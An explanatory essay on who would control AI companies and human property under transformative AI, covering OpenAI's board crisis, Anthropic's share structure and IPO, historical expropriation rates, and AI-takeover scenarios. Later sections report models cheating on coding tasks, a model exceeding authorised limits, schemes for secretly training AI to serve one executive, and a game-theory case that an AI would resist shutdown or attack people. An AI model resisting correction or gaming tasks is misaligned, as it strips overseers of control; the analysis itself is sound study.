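OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Microsoft had invested billions in the company but had no vote on the decision. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, complained to California's Attorney General that the directors had lost their seats for trying to do their job, though one of them, Adam D'Angelo, kept his. Helen Toner, who left, said the decision was about whether the board could supervise the company effectively. Microsoft gained an observer's seat, which let it attend board meetings but not vote.

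OpenAI's board had the right to remove the chief executive but couldn't run the company without its staff. Microsoft's influence came less from its investment than from its ability to offer the staff jobs and computing power. If AI systems did the research, a mass resignation would no longer be much of a threat. That could make it easier for a board to dismiss a chief executive, but also easier for a chief executive who controlled the systems to ignore the board.

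### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it money, and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, arguing that Sam Altman and others had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded. A donor to a nonprofit owns no part of it, so Musk had to argue that his gifts came with promises a court could enforce.

In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it seven months later. Musk's donations had not given him power over the deal comparable to that of the attorneys general, who negotiated conditions before it closed.

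### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and later set up a different arrangement. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the sale, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
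|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, with legal exceptions | Same as Class A |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders on general matters, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. But the seven together have only roughly a tenth of the shares, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which include some stock options.

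Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. It elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation* (2026). This gives it more formal power over the board than all public shareholders combined, though it doesn't manage daily operations.

The trust's power is also limited because the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Zvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Once enough founders leave, their special share will lapse and the trust will have the main say. Zvi thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

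Anthropic has also planned for a hostile buyer. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms after most founders have left. If shareholders can replace only one group each year, a buyer can't quickly take over the board.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking existing investors to approve the founders' special share. These investors presumably expected their shares to remain valuable without control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported Anthropic's warning that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term.

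Anthropic priced the shares at $83, and despite these warnings they opened at $111.50. This shows that investors will pay for profits without control, at least while they can sell to somebody else. It is much weaker evidence of whether they expect their claims to survive full automation, because someone who plans to sell in two years doesn't need to think about that.

In a message published in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to make Anthropic's systems safe and not to bend to business or political pressure. Shareholders who think he is too cautious, for instance because of a pause in training, can sell their shares but can't vote him out.

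Anthropic's need for money could still give investors influence. The Tech Portal puts its committed spending at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the offering, so for now it can pay its bills without accepting new conditions from funders. If revenue later fell short, lenders and new investors could demand conditions that today's shareholders can't.

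### The Pentagon and the White House

The American government put more public pressure on Anthropic in 2026 than any shareholder did, though it owns no controlling stake in the company. According to Alexander, a 2025 contract required the Pentagon to follow the same usage policy as other customers. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked instead to use Anthropic's AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted guarantees that this wouldn't include mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without a human decision, but the Pentagon refused to give them.

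Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two different supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. In August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated unlawfully by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Because Hegseth had used two laws, that ruling may not have settled the dispute. In October the company still listed both the Pentagon and human extinction among the risks to investors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

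Anthropic's managers risked losing the government as a customer to keep their terms of use, and a court sided with them. The ruling is some evidence that the law can protect an AI company from the state. But the Pentagon could buy AI from other developers, so it could accept losing in court. A government might act differently if one company had a decisive military technology and refused to hand it over.

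The White House has so far relied partly on voluntary promises. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, though nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might give shareholders better information about what a developer is doing, but shareholders would still need votes to change it.

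### Whom would the AI obey?

Votes and court orders work because employees, or if necessary the police, carry them out. If AI systems did nearly all of a developer's work, control of the company would depend on whom the systems obeyed. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher who doubts that a superintelligence would respect human property at all, argued in a debate with Alexander that even obedient AI might not protect shareholders. If a chief executive had an AI that served only him, he would hardly step down because the board said it had a legal right to remove him.

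Alexander's reply starts with how developers train AI now. OpenAI trains its models using its published Model Spec, which describes how they should behave. Alexander expects future versions to resemble the instructions a company might give a good remote worker: serve users well, obey national law, and defer to some kind of corporate board. The board would probably come to include government officials.

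He thinks developers will have little time to change this approach between building an AI that works like a good remote employee and building a superintelligence. The new economy could then grow out of the old one, with money and ownership still in place. Rich company leaders and policymakers would want to preserve them, and few people would have time to organise a revolution.

A chief executive who wanted the AI to serve him personally would have to either say so in the published document, where everyone would see it, or secretly train the models on different instructions. Alexander thinks doing this secretly would be very hard. The executive would need to replace the people who train the models with loyal followers skilled enough not to cause a disaster. They would then have to change every important model, probably over months, without anyone alerting the government. The company would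 also need such a large lead that no rival or country could stop it.

Alexander points out that several of Altman's earlier safety teams criticised him, quit and founded competitors. Alexander compares the plan to a hospital director's attempt to get his staff to poison the 1 percent of patients he dislikes.

Others thought Alexander was underestimating how people take power. One pointed out that Stalin did so largely by appointing loyal followers, and that a chief executive could do the same while giving an innocent explanation for each decision. Alexander answered that many people did speak out against Stalin, but that Stalin could have them killed. Another suggested that an executive could have the AI follow whichever version of the document carried a certain digital signature, keep the signing key, and replace the document at the last moment.

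The events of November 2023 offer some support to both sides. OpenAI's employees defended their chief executive against the board that was supposed to control him, but they did so openly, and he wasn't asking them to help him seize power. Their loyalty in a dispute over his job doesn't show that they would keep such a plan secret.

The hospital comparison is also weaker if the whole company acts against outsiders. Employees and shareholders might all expect to gain, so fewer would have a reason to expose the plan. The company could publish one set of instructions and train its AI on another. Alexander thinks any such group would still need help from parts of government and business, including some of the largest shareholders, who might keep money for the same reasons they keep it now.

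That could preserve money but not most people's shares. One participant imagined a board that controlled a superintelligence and divided the superintelligence's output among shareholders, because this would be close to the board's existing legal duty. He put the chance at around 1 or 2 percent. A sceptic replied that people who had conspired to take control would more naturally split everything equally among themselves than reward outsiders who owned more stock.

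Alexander's argument also requires training that makes AI reliably follow its instructions. His critics pointed to models that cheat on programming tasks. One participant replied that models learn to cheat because training accidentally rewards it, and that they otherwise mostly follow the document. Lermen thinks a model could behave well in situations like those it was trained on but differently in new ones, especially if it had a real chance to take power. He also notes that the Model Spec tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. An AI that obeyed that rule could still respect people's property, but owners would also need somebody to stop other people from taking it.

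OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, supports the critics' view of current training. Alexander doesn't claim that today's models are fully obedient. He says that if people survive, it may be because developers kept trying to train AI to obey and eventually succeeded. Even then, an AI that deferred to the company's board wouldn't necessarily defer to its shareholders, because the foundation chooses OpenAI's board and the trust chooses most of Anthropic's.

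## How often have owners lost their property in the past?

A shareholder who trusts the people running an AI company still needs a state that will enforce her claim. States have stopped enforcing such claims many times, usually after an invasion or a revolution, and sometimes through an ordinary act of parliament. Economists and historians have counted many of these losses, which gives a rough idea of the danger, but the results vary enormously depending on whose property they studied.

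### From counts to yearly risks

To find out how often owners lose their property, one needs a list of everyone who could have lost it, including those who didn't, and the number of years each was exposed. Then:

Yearly risk = number of losses ÷ total years of exposure

Chance of keeping property for n years = (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

If researchers follow ten stock markets for a total of 500 years and five of them collapse, the yearly risk is 1 percent. That sounds small, but it adds up over a lifetime:

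| Yearly risk | Chance of keeping property for 30 years | For 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 61% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% |
| 3% | 40% | 5% |
| 6% | 16% | 0.2% |

The formula assumes that owners face the same chance of losing their property every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, which poorly describes how they have lost it.

### Stock markets that closed or collapsed

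Most estimates of what shares earn come from American data, but NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) points out that the United States had the best-performing stock market of the twentieth century. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collected share prices from 39 markets going back to the 1920s. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose 4.3 percent a year after inflation, more than in any other country. The median elsewhere was 0.8 percent. Leaving dividends aside, American shares became about 24 times as valuable over the period, while shares in the median country less than doubled.

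*Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse* (Bialkowski and Ronn, 2014) identifies 13 cases among 38 countries in the same period when a country's owners lost their basic civil and property rights. The list begins with Germany in 1933, when parliament gave Hitler dictatorial powers, and ends with Egypt in 1952, shortly before Nasser's revolution. Most of the others are countries that Germany annexed or invaded.

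The markets in the tables cover about 2,360 years in total, and the yearly risk of loss was about 0.55 percent. At that rate, an owner has an 85 percent chance of keeping her shares for 30 years and a 58 percent chance of keeping them for 100. If only the four markets that never returned to the sample (Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Egypt) count as losses, the yearly risk falls to 0.17 percent and the chances rise to 95 and 84 percent.

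How often owners have lost their property depends on what counts as a loss. A stock exchange can close without anyone losing shares. Global Financial Data's *World War 1 and Global Stock Markets* records that almost every exchange in the world had closed by 1 August 1914, because governments and brokers feared a panic. London closed for less than a week in September 1939, according to Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets*, while the German exchanges stayed closed from 1944 to 1948.

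Jorion and Goetzmann spread the change in prices evenly over the gap if a market reopened, and assumed that shareholders had lost 75 percent if it closed permanently. Bialkowski and Ronn assume a total loss in both cases and put the country back in the index once property rights are restored. Permanent closures affected as little as 3 percent of the world's share markets under Jorion and Goetzmann's method. Bialkowski and Ronn's method left up to 23.1 percent of the world market out of the index at once in the 1940s.

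The newer method overstates what a typical French shareholder lost. France surrendered in June 1940, but trading resumed in March 1941 and most French companies survived the war. The method is much more accurate for Jewish shareholders, because the occupiers and the Vichy government confiscated Jewish property. Bialkowski and Ronn argue that a government able to take away one group's rights can do the same to anybody, and that money is worth nothing to a person who can't safely spend it. They accept that their figure is an upper bound. Their argument seems right about the danger French owners faced, but not about how much most of them lost.

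They also had to decide which dictatorships to count. They left out most military coups, including Pinochet's in Chile, because people under these regimes could usually go on trading if they stayed out of politics. Obedience would not have guaranteed that in occupied Poland or revolutionary Russia.

Their count leaves out Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 for lack of market data. Shareholders in both countries lost everything. St Petersburg's exchange closed in 1914, reopened in 1917, and closed again after the October Revolution. Shanghai's closed when Japanese forces arrived in 1941, reopened in 1946, and closed again in 1949, the year Communist forces took the city. It stayed closed until 1990.

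The *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) covers 21 countries with continuous records since 1900, and others with shorter or broken ones. The trade publication Investment Officer reports that their database shows total wipeouts in Russia in 1917 and 2022 and in China in 1949. Adding Russia and China to the 21 countries with continuous records gives three wipeouts in roughly 2,800 market-years, or about 0.1 percent a year. This is a fifth of the rate from Bialkowski and Ronn's list, mainly because Germany, France and Japan count here as survivors.

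The Russian loss of 2022 also differed from that of 1917 because a share's value depended on who owned it. After the invasion of Ukraine, foreigners could no longer sell their Russian shares, and index providers valued those shares at close to nothing. Russians could soon trade the same shares in Moscow.

These figures all describe people who owned listed shares in countries developed enough to have a stock exchange. They leave out peasants, shopkeepers and most of the colonised world.

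### Eleven losses in seven years

Of the 13 losses that Bialkowski and Ronn list, 11 happened between 1938 and 1944, six of them in 1940. More than a third of the 31 markets in their tables that were open at the start of 1938 had dropped out by the end of 1944. Japan is counted among these because its price data stop in July 1944. A market's yearly risk of loss was about 6 percent in those seven years, compared with about 0.1 percent in the other 69 years of the period.

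Almost no year therefore had losses close to the average of 0.55 percent. The average overstates the risk to owners in peacetime and greatly understates the risk to an owner in Warsaw in 1939. Losses cluster because they have common causes. One army can overrun six countries in a year, and one successful revolution can encourage others.

Clustering also makes diversification less protective. Bialkowski and Ronn consider a dollar invested outside the United States in 1921 and spread across markets in proportion to the size of their economies. They calculate that it would have grown to about $47 before inflation by 1996, assuming each of the 13 events destroyed everything invested in the affected country. With the older treatment of closures, it would have grown to about $102. The investment grew because some markets were always out of the armies' reach. Spreading money across countries would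 give much less protection against AI that transformed all of them at about the same time.

Share prices gave owners little warning. Bialkowski and Ronn compared four countries, measuring prices in dollars:

| Country | Fall in share prices | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 23% before trading ended in August 1939 | Invasion, then half a century without a stock market |
| France | 23% before trading ended in May 1940 | Defeat and occupation |
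| Sweden | 36% from peak to trough | Stayed out of the war |
| United Kingdom | 55% from February 1938 to July 1940 | Survived, and prices more than doubled by May 1945 |

Prices fell further in the two countries where owners kept their rights than in the two where owners lost them. The comparison is a little unfair, since Polish and French investors could no longer trade when the worst news came. But they had been free to sell until then, and evidently most of them didn't expect a catastrophe. Poland's most popular daily newspaper was still printing confident headlines about the military balance on the morning of the invasion.

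Dimson and colleagues likewise found no relationship between an index of geopolitical threats and world share returns over the following month or year. This is a reason not to take much comfort from today's low interest rates, since Polish investors probably also expected to keep their property.

### Foreign companies and the governments that seize them

Governments seize foreign companies more often than they abolish stock markets. Stephen Kobrin's *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980) counted 511 acts of forced divestment by 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. These acts affected 1,535 firms.

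The yearly risk depends on how many foreign firms could have lost their property. If the 1,535 firms were one in twenty of those, the risk to each was about 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.3 percent if they were one in five. Dividing by the 76 countries instead would exaggerate the risk, because the list includes only countries that took property.

The seizures peaked in the mid-1970s and had almost ended by the mid-1980s. Christopher Hajzler (2012), in *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments*, studied a smaller revival between 1993 and 2006, in which mines and oilfields were frequent targets. Estimating the risk from a single decade would have been misleading, since seizures were far rarer in the 1980s than in the 1970s but returned in Venezuela and Bolivia in the 2000s.

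Tomz and Wright (2008) offer a theory of when governments take property. In their model, foreigners own a fraction α of a project, and the government sees how much it has produced before deciding whether to honour their claim. It seizes the whole output if

U(output) > U((1 − α) × output) + prize

U is how much the country's leader values consumption, and the prize is what the country gains by keeping its word, such as good relations with future investors. The result depends on the curvature of U, which also appeared in the formula for interest rates. A leader with high curvature strongly dislikes consuming less in a bad year but cares little for extra money in a good one.

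Suppose foreigners own half the project. The table shows what the leader gains by seizing their half, on the scale that U measures.

| Leader's curvature | Gain from seizure when output is 1 | Gain when output is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If the prize for honouring the claim is 0.8, a leader with a curvature of 2 seizes the project in the bad year, out of desperation, while one with a curvature of 0.5 seizes it in the good year, because there is more to take. The leader whose curvature is between these values never seizes it.

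Debt is different because the country owes the same amount however little it produces. Tomz and Wright show that a government in their model is more tempted to default in bad years, whatever its leader's attitude to risk. Lenders know this and charge higher interest, which makes default even more tempting. In their simulations, governments defaulted on loans more often than they seized foreign companies, except under the most risk-tolerant leaders.

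When a country in Tomz and Wright's model can raise money through both loans and shares, it raises amounts small enough that default or expropriation is hardly ever worthwhile. Only the most risk-averse leaders do either, and they do so at most 4 percent of the time. But when Tomz and Wright halved the prizes, both became a real danger again. Foreign owners are therefore fairly safe while a country needs them, but a shock that makes many countries need them less, such as a jump in the price of oil, could set off a wave of expropriations.

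*Foreign asset expropriation and sovereign bond ratings in the developing world* (Biglaiser, Lee and Yoo, 2025) cites research showing that governments pay less for long-term borrowing after they expropriate foreign companies. Lenders apparently don't punish a government for taking someone else's property, and may even like the extra income it can use to repay them.

In this model, an AI boom would count as an extremely good year. Whether it put owners at greater risk of losing their property would depend on how much leaders wanted even more wealth and whether private investors still had anything to offer them.

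### Savings, land and revolutions

Hyperinflation can destroy the value of cash without changing its owners' legal rights. Steve Hanke and Nicholas Krus (2012) listed 56 episodes in *World Hyperinflations* in which prices rose by at least 50 percent in a month. After a year at that pace, cash loses more than 99 percent of its value. In the worst case, Hungary in July 1946, prices doubled about every 15 hours.

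All but one of the 56 hyperinflations happened after 1900. If about 100 countries had their own money in an average year since then, each country's yearly risk was roughly 0.5 percent, though this is a crude estimate. Hyperinflations also cluster, and most came after one of the world wars or after the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Investment Officer mentions that the German hyperinflation of 1922 and 1923 destroyed the country's bonds, while German shares kept some of their value.

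Governments have often deliberately taken land from its owners. Michael Albertus (2015) found in *Autocracy and Redistribution* that dictatorships have usually redistributed more land than democracies. A dictator who doesn't depend on the landowning elite can use redistribution to weaken possible rivals and win over peasants, while landowners in a democracy can often resist through the courts and legislature. This is some evidence against the view that voters are the main threat to large fortunes. A small group that seized power with the help of AI might have more reason than voters to ruin people who were already rich.

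Walter Scheidel (2017) argues in *The Great Leveler* that only four things have ever greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilisation war, violent revolution, the collapse of states, and plague. Japan's richest 1 percent received about 20 percent of national income in 1938 and about 6 percent in 1945, although Japanese law recognised private property throughout. Scheidel's book can't provide a yearly risk because it studies the great levellings, and wars and epidemics that left the rich as rich as before are much more common.

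Even a revolution can leave most property with its owners. The French revolutionaries abolished the nobility's privileges and confiscated the land of the Church and of nobles who had fled, but they declared property a natural right. Piketty argues that they accepted most of what the old lords owned as legitimate. Many nobles kept a good deal of their capital, although a LessWrong post asking how much they kept assumes that revolutionaries took it by force. Wealth in France became more concentrated over the following century, and on the eve of the First World War it was more concentrated than in the 1780s.

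Piketty also describes how safe owners must have felt in 1914, when private property seemed as permanent as the colonial empires. Within three decades the Soviet Union had abolished private ownership of businesses and land, and China and Eastern Europe soon followed. Private property survived in Western Europe, but nationalisation, rent controls and steep taxes greatly reduced its value to the rich.

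### Compensation

Governments that abolish a kind of property sometimes compensate the owners. When Britain ended slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament gave slaveholders £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to go on working without pay for several years. When Russia freed its serfs in 1861, the state compensated the landlords and charged the peasants for it in instalments over more than four decades.

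Most American slaveholders received no compensation when slavery was abolished. Congress paid owners in Washington, D.C., up to $300 for each person freed in 1862, but the Southern states were then at war with the federal government, which would have had to pay the other owners. After the South's defeat, the Fourteenth Amendment made it illegal to compensate former slaveholders.

British slaveholders were compensated for abolition because they had friends in Parliament whose votes the government needed. Southern planters, whose legal titles had been equally good under American law, got nothing because they had just lost a war. In general, owners seem to get compensation when they can still block or delay a reform. If AI deprived them of that power, a constitutional promise to pay might be hard to enforce.

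A promise to pay can also lose its value. In Japan's land reform after the Second World War, the government paid landlords in bonds, at prices fixed before the worst of the inflation. By the time many landlords got their money, it bought very little.

### Did the families recover?

White Southern slaveholders lost a great deal of wealth, but their families soon regained most of their position. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson (2021) compared families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Those with more of their wealth in slaves were much poorer by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Ager and colleagues think that marriages and connections to other elite families helped, and they found less evidence that the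 sons had inherited special skills.

The Chinese Communists took land from landlords, killed many of them, and later tried to keep their children out of good schools and jobs. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) found that this made people more equal for a generation, but that people whose grandparents belonged to the old elite now earn about 16 percent more than others and have had about 11 percent more schooling. The families never got their land back, but they passed on knowledge, attitudes and family ties, which helped their descendants earn more once China allowed people to get rich again.

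Both studies cover only families whose descendants researchers could find, so they miss people who died without children or fled abroad. They also measure a family's place relative to others, so a family can count as recovered if a grandson became an engineer, even though his grandfather, a landlord, was shot in 1950.

The more serious limitation is that owners who lost their property under transformative AI might not be able to recover the way these families did. The grandchildren in China used their education to earn higher wages in an economy that needed educated workers, and full automation would end such wages. Connections might still help if they led to somebody who controlled AI systems. So although the historical record of recovery is fairly strong, it is a poor reason for owners to feel safe.

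### Owners with far stronger neighbours

In all the cases so far, owners lost property to people with broadly similar abilities. Some writers think people living with advanced AI would be more like a society that meets a far more powerful one.

The Spanish conquered the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521 with the help of many thousands of local allies. Spanish leaders took the empire's gold and gave their soldiers the right to collect labour and tribute from whole towns. Epidemics killed most of the population over the following century, and Spaniards acquired much of the emptied land.

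But the conquest didn't abolish all local property. The Tlaxcalans, who had fought beside Cortés, kept a good deal of self-government. Many villages kept common land and defended it in colonial courts. Cortés granted the town of Tacuba and its tribute to Moctezuma's daughter, and some of the emperor's descendants received a pension from the Spanish crown and then from Mexico until 1934. The conquerors were few and needed local people to grow food, work the mines and keep order, so those who could offer help were able to keep something in return.

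The Aboriginal people of Tasmania had much less to bargain with. British settlers arrived in 1803, when several thousand people probably lived on the island. The settlers wanted land for sheep and had convicts to do the work. The colonial government gave the land away without making a treaty with anyone who lived on it. After years of killings and disease, officials moved most of the roughly 200 survivors to Flinders Island in the 1830s, and by 1847 only 47 of the people there were alive. Their descendants and those of other Aboriginal families from Tasmania still live in Australia, but the original owners lost almost everything.

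These two cases suggest that it matters a great deal whether the stronger side needs the weaker side's work. Full automation would remove that need, so it looks more like Tasmania than Mexico. But two cases can't establish a rule, and Tasmania was also a small island whose people couldn't get allies or weapons from elsewhere.

In the United States the loss took longer and involved much more law. *Effects of Land Dispossession and Forced Migration on Indigenous Peoples in North America* (Farrell et al., 2021) compares the historical lands of Indigenous peoples in what is now the contiguous United States with the lands their nations hold today. The total area has shrunk by almost 99 percent. About 42 percent of the peoples in the historical records now have no recognised land. The rest hold on average 2.6 percent of their former area, often far from where they used to live, in places with more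 extreme heat and less oil and gas.

A loss of 99 percent over 400 years works out to only about 1.1 percent a year. A generation of owners could have seen their neighbours lose a little land at a time and concluded that most land was safe.

The American government ratified more than 350 treaties with these peoples, which gave many of them written claims that American courts recognised. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but within a few years the army had forced most of the Cherokee to leave it. In 1903 the court ruled that Congress could break a treaty whenever it chose. The government also took land by turning it into the kind of property settlers understood. An 1887 law divided tribal land into private plots and let the government sell the rest. Many of the new owners later sold or lost their plots, and tribal holdings fell from 138 million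 acres to 48 million by 1934.

Courts sometimes made the government pay for land it had taken, but only long afterward. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land.

Weak peoples don't always lose their property. These cases are a biased sample, because people remember the Tasmanians for what happened to them. A base rate would also have to include peoples whose stronger neighbours left them alone, or who found a protector. Tonga, for instance, came under British protection, but its constitution kept foreigners from buying land, and Tongans still own it. Where many settlers wanted the land, such cases seem to be much rarer than dispossession, but nobody can put a reliable percentage on it.

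### Owners who outlived their economic role

Other groups have lost their economic importance but kept their property. In 1800 Britain's landowners dominated its economy and Parliament. Over the next century industry and trade grew far larger than farming, and from the 1870s cheap American grain drove down farm rents. Landowners lost income and gradually lost control of Parliament, but nobody confiscated their estates. Many sold land because of falling rents and inheritance taxes. A few who owned land in growing cities became richer than ever, including the Grosvenors, who still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London.

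Ireland is a harder test because most tenants wanted the landlords gone. The British government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and, from 1903, paid landlords a bonus on top of the sale price. The landlords lost their estates but received money for them.

These owners had several advantages that people might lack under transformative AI. They started out in charge of the state and gave up control over about a century. Industrialists often bought country houses or married into landed families, so they had no wish to weaken property law. Rich and poor also remained one species living under one set of courts. Factory owners relied on the same judges as dukes to protect their property, so they had good reason to leave the dukes' property alone.

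Dimson and colleagues found that railways made up 63 percent of the value of the American stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1 percent now. Railway shares still outperformed the market over that period. An industry can shrink in importance while its owners do well, provided the law continues to protect their property.

Retired people are the most familiar example of owners who keep their property while doing little paid work. They own a large part of the houses and shares in rich countries, and younger, stronger people don't take this property from them. Some of the reasons, such as family affection and retired people's votes, would still apply after automation. But workers also respect old people's property because they expect to retire too, a reason that doesn't apply to AI systems.

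Retirement may also be a poor test because retired people live among workers, soldiers and officials who share their interest in secure property, whereas full automation would put everyone out of work at once.

### Choosing a comparison

If markets continue under human law, peacetime stock markets, retired people and British landowners are reasonable starting points. Their records suggest that an owner's risk of losing property is perhaps 0.1 percent a year, not counting losses to taxes and bad investments. If a few people seized power with the help of AI, closer comparisons would be Russia in 1917, China in 1949 and the dictators who broke up large estates, and an owner's connections to the new rulers might matter more than any average rate of loss. If AI systems were in charge, the comparison would be with conquered peoples, though an AI system might want very different things from a settler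 looking for pasture. If humans went extinct, every owner would lose everything, so no historical comparison is needed.

The choice between these groups matters more than the precision of any one count. Suppose an owner has a 97 percent chance of keeping her property for 30 years if the future resembles peacetime markets, and a 5 percent chance if it resembles a conquest. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that conquest is the right comparison, her overall chance of keeping the property is 88 percent. If she thinks the two comparisons are equally likely to be right, it is 51 percent. Raising the peacetime risk of loss from 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year would lower the 88 percent figure only to 78 percent.

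Suppose an owner thinks her family's yearly risk of losing its property is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 6 percent. The family has about a 90 percent chance of keeping the property for a century at the lower risk and almost no chance at the higher one, so its overall chance is about 45 percent. If she averaged the two yearly risks first, she would get about 3 percent a year and wrongly conclude that the chance was only around 5 percent. She is mostly uncertain about which of the two risks she faces, and she would find out by waiting a few decades.

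The risk to owners may also depend more on how much upheaval they live through than on how many years pass. Owners lost their property in wars and revolutions, and lost little in quiet years. If takeoff packed a century of upheaval into ten years, the 0.55 percent yearly risk from Bialkowski and Ronn's list would rise to more than 5 percent a year for that decade. An owner would then face the same 42 percent chance of losing everything that earlier owners faced over a hundred years, with much less time to move her money or build ties with the winning side.

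## Would AI systems more capable than people respect human property?

Conquered peoples who kept some of their land usually had something the conquerors needed. People might have nothing similar to offer AI systems that could do every job better than humans. If those systems also had their own aims and people could no longer control them, human owners would keep their property only if the systems had some reason to leave it alone.

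The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer law to values* (2009), thinks shared law could give AI systems a reason to respect human property. He compares a future full of very capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. She no longer has many skills to sell, so she looks for low prices, people she likes, and safety from thieves, and cares much less about how the locals answer surveys on their values. Hanson expects the robots' economy to be so rich that even a modest income from property would buy people a comfortable life.

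He was disagreeing with a workshop of two dozen experts, most of whom thought it very important to give robots the right values. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he accepts that values matter but thinks worrying about them distracts people from better precautions. He wants people and robots to live among each other, so that many alliances include both, and to keep the peace through the same institutions.

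Hanson's forecast depends on the robots applying the same law to people as they apply to each other, which they might not do. A legal system can keep working for its own members after it stops protecting outsiders, as foreign owners of Russian shares found in 2022.

### Why both sides might attack

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think today's law would push people and AI systems into conflict, a problem they model as a game in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider AI that has different aims from people, can anticipate what people will do, and is strong enough that a fight could go either way. People can switch off weaker systems, and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear from people.

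The law treats an AI system as its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it, and the state would help the developer if the system resisted. A system with aims of its own uses computing power that could run a more obedient one, which gives the developer a reason to replace it. But the system can't achieve its aims if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to resist. It would have this reason even if it weren't conscious and didn't hate anyone.

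In the game, each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

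If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If people keep the peace, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace too. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 2,000 in total, when they could have had 6,000 by keeping the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner of a one-sided attack gains more than the fighting destroys, and that attacking is better than being attacked. They acknowledge that other payoffs would give a different game. For instance, if peace were worth more to each side than a successful attack, each would attack only if it feared the other would.

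Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down or retrain it. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them but had to treat it somewhat better, so that it got 1,500 by obeying and they got 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people would prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000.

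That bargain is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. People would also have to give up something valuable every year to keep their promise, so the AI would have good reason to expect them to break it.

### What trade would change

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI system might sell a cancer treatment for computing power to use for its own aims. Both sides would gain, so neither would sacrifice anything by keeping its word.

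A contract between people and AI systems never to destroy each other would be useless, because a destroyed victim couldn't sue. But courts can enforce billions of small bargains between them, and each bargain makes the next more likely. A successful attack would end all of this trade.

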